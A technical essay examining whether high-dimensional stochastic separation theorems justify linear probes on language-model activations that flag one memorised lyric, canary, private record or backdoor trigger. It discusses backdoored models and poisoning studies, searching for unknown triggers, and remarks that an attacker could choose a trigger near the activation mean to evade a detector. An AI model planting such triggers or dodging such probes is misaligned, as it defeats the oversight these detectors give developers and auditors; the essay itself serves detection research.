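# Whether stochastic separation theorems justify linear probes for single memorised items and backdoor triggers

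## The question and the ideas it needs

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes internally on some input, forms a weighted sum of them and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit probes to read out properties of the input or of the network's internal state, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack.

Stochastic separation theorems are results in high-dimensional geometry. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, showed that in a space with many dimensions, and under assumptions about how the points are distributed, a single flat boundary can usually separate one random point from a very large set of others. A linear probe is such a boundary, and a language model computes in spaces with thousands of dimensions. One could therefore try to build a detector for a single memorised sentence, patient's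 file or malicious trigger phrase by recording what the model computes on it and finding a boundary that separates that record from others. This would take little work, and the question is whether the theorems justify it.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. In a transformer, the standard design, these activations form a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) notes that whatever one component adds remains available to all later layers.

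Even small models produce a lot of activation data. One baseline in *ArchSpace* (2026), with 1.9 billion parameters, has 28 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces 14,000 activations of 2,048 numbers each. The six open models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) have between 40 and 88 layers. Talking about "the activation" of a sentence therefore requires choosing a layer and either a token position or a rule for averaging over positions.

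Suppose the activation at some layer and position has just three coordinates, (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe has weights (0.5, 1, 2) and a threshold of 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is above 0.8, so the probe fires. For the activation (1, 1, −0.5), the sum is 0.5, so the probe does not fire. The activations whose sum is exactly 0.8 form a plane, and the probe fires on everything to one side of it. In 2,048 dimensions, this boundary is a hyperplane.

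Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers, which can be put in many places at once without changing what they measure. In one well-known image network, their probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the last layer, so the image's category became easier to read off with depth. They also warned about probes with too many inputs for the available data. Large networks can fit even random labels, and a probe that did the same would give meaningless readings. A probe for a single item is an extreme case of this problem, because it has one positive example and thousands of adjustable weights.

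Probes are attractive because they need little computation. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their best probes, which were more elaborate than a plain weighted sum, performed about as well as classifiers built from full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

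### What people would like to flag

A memorised item is a training example that the model can reproduce or otherwise treats differently because it trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, describe memorisation loosely as the model giving a training sequence unusually high probability. They reserve "extraction" for cases where a prompt reliably gets the model to reproduce the sequence, so a model may well have memorised text that nobody can get it to print. Memorisation matters partly because of copyright. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that memorisation of song lyrics inside a language model is itself an act of reproduction.

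To study memorisation under controlled conditions, researchers plant test strings, called canaries, in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and compared the probability the trained model gave it with the probability of the same sentence with other numbers. The planted number was the most likely, about fifteen times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it in one digit. In another run, they added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, and the model completed the number from its first three digits. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), researchers add canaries in the form of secret codes to fine-tuning samples. They then check whether the model outputs the right code and how high it ranks that code among the alternatives, because the ranking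 can reveal traces of memorisation that never appear in generated text.

A sensitive record, such as a card number or a medical file, is one that somebody has reason to protect whether or not the model memorised it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) considers that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and wants supervisory authorities to assess claims of anonymity case by case. A developer facing such an assessment would benefit from a readout that needs little compute and shows when the model is using a particular person's record.

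A backdoor trigger is an input pattern that makes a tampered model switch to a planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless case, a family of language models that continue an English prompt in French when it ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The trigger phrases in this family succeed up to 99% of the time. The main measurements use the activation at the trigger's last token, because earlier work on the same models had found that the signal passes through that position. An attacker would choose a more harmful behaviour, and may not need much access to install it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples required hardly grows with scale. One aim of the TrojAI research programme, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final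 Report* (2026), was to find out whether linear probes can detect an activated backdoor.

In each case the hoped-for tool is a single-item detector, a linear probe meant to fire on one particular lyric, canary, record or trigger and on nothing else. (A shared-direction probe is a different instrument: researchers train it on many examples to detect a property they have in common, such as being memorised.)

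### The Fisher discriminant for one point

*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for computing a weight vector from a single example without iterative training. The method adapts the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

1. Collect a cloud of activations from ordinary inputs and subtract the cloud's mean from every vector, the stored one included.
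2. Drop the directions in which the cloud hardly varies.
3. Whiten, which means changing coordinates linearly so that the cloud has equal variance in every direction and no correlations.
4. Take the inner product of the stored activation x with a new activation y, that is, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up. Write this (x, y). The point x is separable from y at threshold α if (x, y) is below α(x, x), where α lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise the detector fires.

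Suppose the cloud has mean (1, 0, 2), and its coordinates are uncorrelated with standard deviations 2, 1 and 0.5. The stored activation is (5, −1, 3). Subtracting the mean gives (4, −1, 1), and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives x = (2, −1, 2), so (x, x) = 9. With α = 0.8, the detector fires when an input's inner product with x is above 7.2. A new input produces the activation (3, 1, 3), which becomes y = (1, 1, 2) after the same centring and scaling. Its inner product with x is 2 − 1 + 4 = 5, so the detector does not fire. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 4.5 and the detector fires on the same input.

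Whitening stops the coordinates with the largest spread from dominating the sum. Step 2 comes before whitening (step 3) because whitening divides by the spread, and dividing by a spread close to zero turns noise into huge coordinates. Even after this preprocessing, the result is an ordinary linear probe. In the example's original coordinates, it has weights (1, −1, 4) and, at α = 0.8, a threshold of 16.2.

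### Hits and false alarms

A detector's true positive rate is how often it fires when an input contains the item. Its false positive rate is how often it fires when an input does not. Lowering α can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

A detector for a single item looks for something rare, so even a low false positive rate can make most of its alarms false. Suppose the item appears in 10 of a million inputs, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will fire correctly 9 times and wrongly about 1,000 times, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

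Both rates also depend on which inputs one counts. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately on random traffic and on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are difficult to tell from attacks. For the canary above, the hard negatives would be sentences such as "The random number is 281265117". A detector could have a very low false positive rate on general web text and still fire on all of them.

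### Three claims

The argument from the theorems to a useful detector depends on three claims that are easy to conflate.

The existence claim holds if some hyperplane separates the recorded activation from every activation on a finite list. Anyone with the list can check a proposed hyperplane by computing one weighted sum per entry. The separation theorems are about this claim. For example, Gorban and Tyukin calculate that for 2.7 million points drawn independently and uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions, the probability that every point can be separated from all the others by a hyperplane is above 99%.

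The generalisation claim concerns inputs outside the original list. The same hyperplane must not fire on new, unrelated inputs, but it must fire when the item reappears in another context. The second requirement is difficult because an activation depends on the preceding text, so the same sentence in a new document will not produce the same vector. The two requirements also call for opposite changes to α. The claim can be settled only with fresh data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones, even with far more than one training example.

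Attribution is the further claim that when the detector fires, the model must have memorised the item or somebody must have planted the trigger. Supporting it requires a comparison with similar items that the model never trained on, or with a model that nobody tampered with. Cooper and colleagues argue for such comparisons when studying generated text. The model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the ten-token passage endings they tested from Wikipedia text in its training data. It also reproduced endings from matched passages outside its training data, at roughly 24% of that rate. It can only have guessed those, so reproducing an ending does not by itself show memorisation.

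The same problem is more acute for probes. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report that a probe trained to tell one memorised string from one control string reached perfect accuracy on every model they tested, but did so by detecting the tokens rather than memorisation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for AI agents, warns that a monitor can rank harmful above harmless inputs almost without error (an AUC of .998, where 1 is perfect) without identifying the malicious content. With triggers, a feature that recognises the phrase also may not drive the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues found internal features that fired reliably on triggered prompts, yet switching many of them off rarely stopped the model from changing language.

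### Known items and unknown ones

Every version of the single-item detector starts from a stored activation, and recording one requires running the item through the model. The method therefore only works for people who already have the item, such as a publisher with the lyrics, a hospital with the file, or a security team that has recovered a trigger phrase from an incident. Someone who only suspects a backdoor can't use it, because they don't have the trigger to run through the model.

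Discovering an unknown item is a search problem. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) formulates the search for a trigger as finding the tokens, length and position in the prompt that maximise the harmfulness of the model's output. Position mattered very little, so the search puts each candidate at the front of the prompt. For memorised data, Carlini and colleagues searched possible secrets for those to which a model assigned the highest probability, and extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on the emails of the energy company Enron. Neither search starts from a recorded activation, and a theorem about separating a given point from other points does not show where to find an unknown one.

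People who do hold the item can instead use ordinary text search, which is exact and takes almost no compute. It will find a known trigger phrase or card number that appears verbatim in a prompt or a reply. A detector on activations is worth adding only if it catches cases that text search misses, such as a reworded record or a memorised passage that affects the model's computation without appearing in the text. In those cases the new activation differs from the stored one, so they fall under the generalisation claim.

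## What the separation theorems prove

The separation theorems grew out of a question about convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. A point is a corner of the hull exactly when some hyperplane separates it from all the other points. So if every point in a set is a corner, each one has a linear probe that fires on it and on no other point in the set.

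In two or three dimensions, most points of a large random cloud lie inside its convex hull, where no hyperplane can separate one from the rest. Bárany and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, found that the opposite holds in high dimensions. In Gorban and colleagues' restatement, M points drawn uniformly from a ball in n dimensions are all corners of their hull with probability above 1 − c², as long as M is at most c × 2^(n/2). With c = 0.1 and n = 100, more than 100 trillion points can be drawn and the probability is still above 99%. This limit on M can't be raised by much.

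Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, described the same effect for points from a normal distribution. When the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction of the number of points and both are large, every point is on the surface of the hull. Even the straight line between a typical pair of points stays on the surface. They also ran millions of computer trials with other distributions and found the abrupt changes at the same places, apart from discrepancies that shrank as the problems grew. They left open which distributions behave like the normal one in this respect.

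Results of this kind prove that a separating hyperplane exists but don't show where it is. Finding it takes an optimisation procedure such as a support vector machine, whose running time grows between quadratically and cubically with the number of points. Gorban, Tyukin and Romanenko (2016) proved in *The Blessing of Dimensionality* that no search is needed for uniform points in a ball, because a hyperplane perpendicular to x, which is again the Fisher discriminant, almost always separates x from the other points.

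Their proof uses the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 50 dimensions, 99.998% of it lies in the outermost fifth of the radius, so a random point x is almost certainly there. A hyperplane perpendicular to x, at 0.8 of the radius from the centre, then cuts off a cap that contains x. The cap fits inside half of a ball with 0.6 times the radius, so its share of the volume is at most 0.6^50/2, or about 4 in a trillion, and another random point will hardly ever land in it. With a billion other points, x is separable from all of them with probability 0.996. With 1,000 points, the probability that every one is separable from all the rest is above 0.985.

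The same result holds in an ellipsoid, since a linear change of coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball and keeps hyperplanes flat. A year later, Gorban and Tyukin extended it to points in a cube, provided their coordinates are independent. They also tested it on samples of 20,000 random points from cubes of up to 5,000 dimensions. The probability that a random point was separable was often much higher than their formula guaranteed, so the formulas are pessimistic, at least for data this regular.

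Points can be linearly separable without being Fisher-separable, because the Fisher hyperplane is fixed in advance. Take x = (1, 0) and y = (2, 5). The inner product (x, y) is 2 and (x, x) is 1, so the Fisher detector for x fires on y at every permitted α, even though a threshold on the second coordinate would separate them. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2020) compares the two kinds of separability in simulations with up to 10,000 points. When every point had to be separable from every other, unrestricted hyperplanes succeeded at noticeably lower dimensions than Fisher's. When one random point had to be separated from the rest, which is the case that matters for a single-item detector, the two success rates were close.

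### The central theorem

The early proofs assumed that all the points are drawn independently from the same distribution. Gorban and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2018 because data in working systems seldom satisfy it. Their theorem concerns a finite set Y of |Y| points and one further point x, all within a ball of radius 1. The choice of radius doesn't matter, since dividing all the vectors by the same length doesn't affect whether the points can be separated.

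The set Y can be arbitrary, and x is a random point whose probability density is at most C/r^n times that of the uniform distribution on the ball. Here C is a constant, the threshold α is above 1/2, and r lies between 1/(2α) and 1. If |Y| is below δ(2rα)^n/C, then x is separable from every point of Y at threshold α with probability above 1 − δ.

The proof has four steps.

1. Fix one point y in Y and ask which positions of x would fail. Separation fails when α(x, x) ≤ (x, y). Dividing by α and completing the square turns this into |x − y/(2α)| ≤ |y|/(2α), where the bars stand for length. So the failing positions fill a ball with its centre at y/(2α) and radius |y|/(2α).
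2. Compare volumes. Since y is in the unit ball, |y| is at most 1 and the excluded ball has a radius of at most 1/(2α). Volume scales with the n-th power of the radius, so the excluded ball has at most (1/(2α))^n times the volume of the unit ball. With α = 0.8, this is 39% in a plane, 0.9% in 10 dimensions and about 4 × 10^−21 in 100.
3. Go from volume to probability. If x were uniform, its chance of landing in the excluded ball would be at most that share. A density up to C/r^n times higher raises the chance to at most C(1/(2rα))^n. This still shrinks with n, because r is above 1/(2α) and so 2rα is above 1.
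4. Add up over Y. The chance that x lands in at least one of the |Y| excluded balls is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, |Y| × C(1/(2rα))^n. Requiring this to be below δ gives the bound on |Y|.

To illustrate the first step in the plane, let α = 0.8 and y = (0.8, 0), so the excluded ball is a disc around (0.5, 0) with radius 0.5. The position x = (0.6, 0.3) is inside the disc, since (x, y) = 0.48 is greater than α(x, x) = 0.36. The position x = (0.3, 0.8) is outside it, since (x, y) = 0.24 is less than α(x, x) = 0.584.

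Every excluded ball also has the origin on its surface, which is the mean of the data after centring. If the cloud is symmetric, a point very close to the mean is therefore inside the excluded balls of roughly half the points in the cloud. The theorem still holds because a random x rarely lands that close to the mean.

### How many points it allows

*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) gives an example with α = 0.8, r = 0.75, C = 1 and a required probability of 99%. These values give 2rα = 1.2 and a bound on |Y| of 0.01 × 1.2^n.

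| Dimension n | How far the density may exceed the uniform one | Points in Y, one random x to separate | Points, each to separate from every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.7 times | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.7 million times | 91 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^12 times | 828,180 | 910 |
| 200 | 9.7 × 10^24 times | 6.8 × 10^13 | 8.2 million |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10^124 times | 1.5 × 10^77 | 3.9 × 10^38 |

An entry below 1 means the theorem guarantees nothing. Entries in the fourth column are much lower than those in the third because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, and any pair can fail. The third column applies to a detector for a single item. The fourth applies to a database with a separate detector for each record, and it requires every record to be random, given the positions of the others.

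The factors in the second column allow less concentration than their size suggests. A uniform distribution on a ball of radius 0.75 has (1/0.75)^n times the density of a uniform distribution on the unit ball, and in 100 dimensions this is the factor of 3.1 trillion. In that case, the theorem tolerates data about as concentrated as a uniform distribution on a ball with three quarters of the full radius.

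The growth rate depends only on the product 2rα, so a lower threshold and more concentrated data reduce it in the same way. For a perfectly uniform x in 100 dimensions, the formula allows about 10^28 points at α = 1 and 3 × 10^18 at α = 0.8. At α = 0.6 it allows 828,180, the same as in the published example, because 2 × 0.6 × 1 is also 1.2. At α = 0.5 it allows none, since an excluded ball can then be as large as the whole unit ball. This limits the proof's use for a detector that must recognise its item in altered form, because such a detector needs a low α.

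For data of equal length the picture is better. Some systems rescale every vector to length 1, which puts the data on the surface of a sphere. Then (x, x) = 1, the inner product (x, y) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the detector fires on everything within a fixed angle of x. For points spread uniformly over the sphere, Gorban and colleagues derive the probability of a false match between two of them, for large n, as approximately

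(1 − α²)^((n−1)/2) / (α√(2π(n−2))).

In 100 dimensions this is about 5 × 10^−24 at α = 0.8, 5 × 10^−8 at α = 0.5 and 0.001 at α = 0.3. Thresholds below 1/2 are therefore usable here, though at 0.3 the detector would fire on one input in several hundred to a thousand. In 10 dimensions, it would fire on roughly one in 600 even at a threshold of 0.8. The n in all these formulas is the number of dimensions the data actually fill, which can be far below the number of coordinates in an activation. For example, points along a straight line are one-dimensional however many coordinates describe them.

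### What the data must look like

The density bound is one way to prevent a small region from containing a large share of the data. Gorban and colleagues also give a more general condition, smeared absolute continuity (SmAC). It requires constants A > 0, C > 0 and B between 0 and 1 that do not depend on the dimension n or the number of points. For any convex region with at most A^n times the volume of the unit ball, each data point must fall inside the ball and outside that region with probability at least 1 − CB^n, wherever the other data points are.

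Under this condition the number of linearly separable points can grow exponentially with n. This is possible because the convex hull of exponentially many points in a ball has an exponentially small share of the ball's volume, provided the growth is slow enough. The next point will therefore almost certainly fall outside the hull, so a hyperplane can separate it from the earlier points. The data need not be identically distributed, and a few points may lie outside the ball. Gorban and colleagues present this result as an answer to Donoho and Tanner's open problem.

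SmAC excludes data confined to a plane or other flat slice of the larger space, because such a slice is convex, has no volume and contains all the data. Data on a curved surface can still satisfy it. Points spread evenly over a sphere do, since no convex region of very small volume contains much of the sphere. SmAC also excludes exact duplicates but permits fairly tight clusters, for which the exponential guarantee can cover very few points. Suppose 1% of the data are spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.1. That ball has 0.1^n of the volume, so the condition can hold only with A below 0.1. The theorem covers at most b^n points, where b is no greater than exp((A/3)²), here about 1.001, which gives three points in 1,000 dimensions. Even in the best case b is capped at 1.05, which gives at most 131 points in 100 dimensions. These bounds are loose because the proof applies to so many distributions,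 and far more points might be separable in actual data.

The same cluster shows how linear separability differs from Fisher separability. If its centre is 0.8 from the mean, two members x and y are nearly identical vectors, with (x, y) about 0.64 and (x, x) about 0.65, so a Fisher detector for x with α = 0.8 fires on almost the whole cluster. Other hyperplanes can still separate the members, because SmAC guarantees linear separability but not Fisher separability. The central theorem excludes this case by requiring r to be above 1/(2α), and so at least above 1/2. For a Fisher detector to work inside a cluster, the data must first be centred on that cluster. Gorban and colleagues have a separate theorem for this, about clustered points with random noise.

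Other conditions restrict the tails of the distribution. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, which roughly means that it has a single hump and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on any convex shape are log-concave. For independent draws from a whitened log-concave distribution, Gorban and colleagues prove that about exp(b√n) points are Fisher-separable with high probability, for some constant b. This number grows much more slowly than exp(bn).

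Grechuk and colleagues show that no general theorem can do substantially better, using an example in which every coordinate independently follows a two-sided exponential distribution. Separation at α = 1 fails when the sum of x_i·y_i − x_i² over all coordinates is not negative. In a typical pair this sum is about −n. But if one coordinate of x lies between √n and 2√n and the same coordinate of y is above 3√n, that coordinate alone contributes at least n. This is enough to offset the typical −n, and in about half of such cases the full sum is not negative. With exponential tails, the probability that some coordinate takes such values is of order exp(−5.7√n), so if the number of points grows faster than this probability shrinks, failures become practically certain.

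If the coordinates are normally distributed, the probability of a value above 3√n is about exp(−4.5n), so the exponent is again proportional to n. The general condition is strong log-concavity, which means that, for some fixed γ > 0, the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as that of a normal distribution with variance 1/γ. The standard normal distribution has γ = 1. Under this condition, exponentially many points are separable. For α = 1 in 200 dimensions, Grechuk and colleagues guarantee separation with 99% probability for 92,783 points when γ = 0.6, 12 million when γ = 0.8 and 1.8 billion when γ = 1.

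The square root may matter less in practice than it seems. At n = 100, the coincidence in the two-sided exponential example has a probability below 10^−24, so no dataset would be large enough for it to occur. The bigger weakness of the general log-concave theorem is that its constants are unknown, so nobody can use it to calculate whether a particular dataset is small enough.

Text data come in many kinds, so a single-peaked distribution describes them poorly. Grechuk and colleagues therefore also treat mixtures of several strongly log-concave groups. Their bound still applies if the distance from each group's centre to the overall mean is less than α times the average vector length in every group. The tight cluster above fails this condition because its vectors are barely longer than the distance from the overall mean to its centre.

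### Exact bounds for known distributions

The earlier theorems gave sufficient conditions, but nobody knew how far these were from necessary. Grechuk and colleagues settle this for independent draws from a known distribution. Let p be the probability that a random pair fails to separate. A set of M points contains M(M − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number of failures is M(M − 1)p. This is below δ exactly when M is below 1/2 + √(1/4 + δ/p), which leaves only p to calculate. Bounding the expected number is stronger than showing that failures are unlikely, because it also limits how many can occur together in the rare bad cases.

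The gain is small in some cases and decisive in others. For a standard normal distribution with n = 100, α = 0.9 and 99% probability, the earlier formula allowed 276,671 points and the exact one allows 1,141,060. For the uniform ball with n = 200 and α = 0.5, the earlier formula allowed less than one point and the exact one about 661,000. The simple proof therefore failed at α = 1/2 because of a defect in the proof, at least for the uniform ball.

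According to Grechuk and colleagues, the following numbers of points are all separable from one another with 99% probability in 100 dimensions. The entries for the normal and exponential distributions are exact thresholds. The entries for the ball come from simpler formulas that approach the exact threshold as n grows.

| Distribution | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 19,491 | 2.2 billion | 1.6 × 10^14 |
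| Standard normal | 794 | 93,806 | 14 million |
| Exponential, equal in all directions | 218 | 6,662 | 203,805 |

All three are smooth, symmetric textbook distributions with a single centre, but at α = 1 the number of separable points differs between them by a factor of nearly a billion. At the same α, this number doubles with every two extra dimensions for the ball, every four for the normal distribution and about every five for the exponential one. The dimension alone therefore does little to determine how many points are separable.

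For separating one random point from M others, the expected number of failures is M × p, so the permitted M is roughly the square of the table entry. With normal data and α = 0.6, this is about 630,000 instead of 794. With exponential data it is about 48,000.

### Which point has to be random

In the central theorem, Y is a fixed set of points, and x is then drawn at random. The proof doesn't depend on where the points in Y are, so they could be ten thousand copies of the same web page, or points an adversary arranged to make separation as hard as possible. The probability comes entirely from the draw of x, so 99% means that separation succeeds for 99% of possible draws.

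This suits the theory's original purpose. Gorban and his co-authors developed it to correct the mistakes of an existing AI system by adding a small device that recognises a situation in which the system had gone wrong. An unforeseen mistake in operation is at least somewhat like a random draw.

A memorised lyric or a backdoor trigger is not drawn at random. Someone picked the lyric because they own it, and an attacker chose the trigger. Once x is a particular vector, it is either inside one of the excluded balls or outside all of them, and the theorem's probability bound cannot determine which. A single neighbour can prevent separation. For example, if Y contains the vector y = 0.9x, then (x, y) = 0.9(x, x), and a detector with α = 0.8 fires on y in any number of dimensions.

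Suppose an auditor picks one record at random from a hospital's files and compares it with a fixed collection of other texts. If the activations of the hospital's records satisfied the density condition, the theorem would apply to that record. It would not apply to a record chosen because the patient had complained, since that record might be among the 1% for which separation fails. It probably is if it is nearly identical to someone else's.

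Random text doesn't guarantee that the theorem applies either. A canary that ends in nine random digits, for example, has at most a billion possible activations once the rest of the sentence, the layer and the token position are fixed. A finite set of points has no density, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Blurring the activations slightly would give them a density, but they may still all be crowded into a small region because the sentences differ only in their digits. If Y contains other sentences from the same template, the theorem gives no reason to expect the canary to be separable from them.

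Some of the guarantee still holds for a chosen item if the other points are random. In the first step of their 2016 proof, Gorban, Tyukin and Romanenko take any fixed x near the surface of the ball and bound the probability that a random y lands in its cap. Grechuk and colleagues prove a similar inequality on the way to their theorem for strongly log-concave data. If x is fixed and y is drawn at random from whitened data of this kind, the probability that the detector for x fires on y is at most exp(−γα²|x|²/2).

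For a single-item detector, this inequality is more useful than the central theorem because it bounds the false positive rate on random inputs for a specific item. After whitening, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the detector fires when an input lies more than α|x| standard deviations out in the direction of x. In 100 dimensions, a typical whitened vector has length 10. With γ = 1 and α = 0.8, the threshold is then 8 standard deviations and the bound is about 10^−14. With α = 0.5, the bound is about 4 in a million. For an item whose whitened activation has length 4, the bounds rise to 0.6% at α = 0.8 and 14% at α = 0.5. Items farther from the mean are therefore easier to separate, and an attacker who can choose between many triggers could look for one close to the mean.

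When the roles are exchanged, the assumptions apply to the inputs, which must come from a distribution with thin tails and must not depend on x. Unrelated web text might meet these conditions closely enough for the bound to be a fair guide, depending on how its activations are distributed. Near-copies of the item do not, because they are included in the test for their resemblance to x. Neither version of the theorem gives any guarantee for near-copies, so the only way to find out whether the detector fires on them is to run them through the model.

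## How real activations are distributed

Language model activations violate the theorems' conditions in several ways. A linear change of coordinates completely fixes some of these violations but has no effect on others.

### Dominant directions

A language model's activations are anisotropic, meaning that they spread much further in some directions than in others. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2019, Ethayarajh reported that the anisotropy is strong and varies by layer, and Gao and colleagues reported that the vectors can collapse into a narrow cone. In 2021, Timkey and Van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate the usual similarity measures.

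When activations lie in a narrow cone, even unrelated inputs have high cosine similarity. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared mean and its own deviation, and the mean is three times as long as a typical deviation. If the deviations are roughly perpendicular to each other and to the mean, two unrelated activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Without centring, a detector with α = 0.8 then fires on nearly every input.

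Rogue dimensions can cause false positives even after centring. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100, the rest have a standard deviation of 1, and a stored item x has a large coordinate of 100. Then (x, x) is about 14,100, of which the large coordinate contributes 10,000. At α = 0.8, the detector fires on almost any input whose large coordinate is above 113. For normally distributed data, this is 13% of all inputs. After whitening, x has a length of about 64, and an input would have to lie 51 standard deviations out in the direction of x to make the detector fire.

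Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, found other directions in Llama and Mamba models along which the normalised activation is nearly the same for every prompt. They used these directions in place of a constant term that the models lack. A Fisher detector has to drop such directions before whitening.

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) measures how much a model's prediction changes when an activation moves in a given direction. It summarises these effects with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ is the size of the effect in each direction. The ratio is k when k directions affect the prediction equally and the rest have no effect. It grows with depth but stays far below the number of coordinates. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examines how activations vary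 across sets of prompts. For prompts that expect a one-token answer, it reports fewer than 20 effective dimensions in the part of the activation closest to the direction of the model's prediction. A detector that relies on the thousands of other directions may be using information that has almost no effect on the next token, which weakens any claim that the item it detects influences the model.

### What whitening repairs

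Centring removes the shared mean, and whitening removes correlations and unequal spreads. In the example with one large coordinate, the participation ratio of the variances is 2 before whitening and 4,096 after. Stretching a cloud of points, as from a ball into an ellipsoid, therefore doesn't in itself make them harder to separate. But no linear map can separate two identical vectors, and whitening doesn't remove clusters or heavy tails.

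Whitening requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that N points always lie in a flat subspace of at most N − 1 dimensions. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, a covariance matrix estimated from 4,096 or fewer activations therefore has no inverse, and full whitening is impossible.

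A slightly larger sample is not enough either. For N independent samples of normal data in n dimensions, random matrix theory implies that the detector's scores spread about 1/(1 − n/N) times as widely on new inputs as on the sample. For n = 4,096, this factor is 1.7 with 10,000 samples and 1.1 with 41,000. A threshold set on the same sample used for whitening will therefore produce more false alarms than expected.

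The sample size in the rule is the number of independent samples, and tokens from one document are not independent. To get a covariance matrix quickly, Sutton and colleagues took 10,000 activations from only about 20 Wikipedia texts. For testing, they took one activation from each of 20,000 texts to make the samples less dependent on one another.

Discarding directions with little variance reduces the number of samples required. *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis* (Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev, 2019) recommends the common rule of keeping only the principal components (uncorrelated directions ranked by variance) with at least a tenth of the largest component's variance. In the example above, this rule would keep the one large coordinate and discard the other 4,095, so one has to remove or rescale any dominant direction before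 applying it. The whitening can be approximate. For independent coordinates in a cube, Gorban and colleagues require only that each coordinate have some minimum variance.

### Clusters of words, and duplicates

Whitening does not remove clusters, and language model activations cluster by word. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took passages of four Wikipedia sentences, cut each off at a noun in the fourth sentence and recorded the activation at that noun. Each set of 10,000 passages contained between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. In the early and middle layers of their main model, Qwen3-8B (36 layers, 4,096 coordinates), an activation's nearest neighbours were almost all other occurrences of the same noun, although the passages came from all over the corpus. In the last layers, the share of such neighbours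 fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets. Without clustering by word, the share would be about 0.0002 in a set with 5,000 different nouns.

When a backdoor detector reads the activation at the trigger's last token, the activations hardest to separate from it are probably those of the same token in ordinary text. If activations also cluster by topic or template, that would cause the same difficulty.

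Gorban and colleagues recommend dividing clustered data into its clusters and building discriminants within each one. Dividing the data is easy when the clusters correspond to tokens, because anyone who runs the model knows which token produced each activation. They can then subtract that token's average activation, which leaves the variation due to context.

In a standard language model, an activation depends only on the text up to its position, so two documents that begin with the same passage produce the same vectors throughout it, and no probe can separate one copy from the other. If the second copy differs by one digit, the vectors differ from that digit onward, but the theorems put no lower limit on the difference.

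### Why estimates of dimension disagree

After whitening, the number of dimensions that the data fill matters more than the number of coordinates. A finite dataset has no single correct dimension. Binnie and colleagues note that one can always draw a curve through every point, so even a complicated cloud could count as one-dimensional. Each estimator of dimension measures a different property of the data.

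Variance-based estimators count the principal components with substantial variance. The user sets the threshold for "substantial", and the estimate can be very sensitive to it. Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances between points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a small radius grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the ratio of a point's distances to two of its neighbours can be used to estimate d. Separability-based estimators count how often a random pair of points fails the Fisher test.

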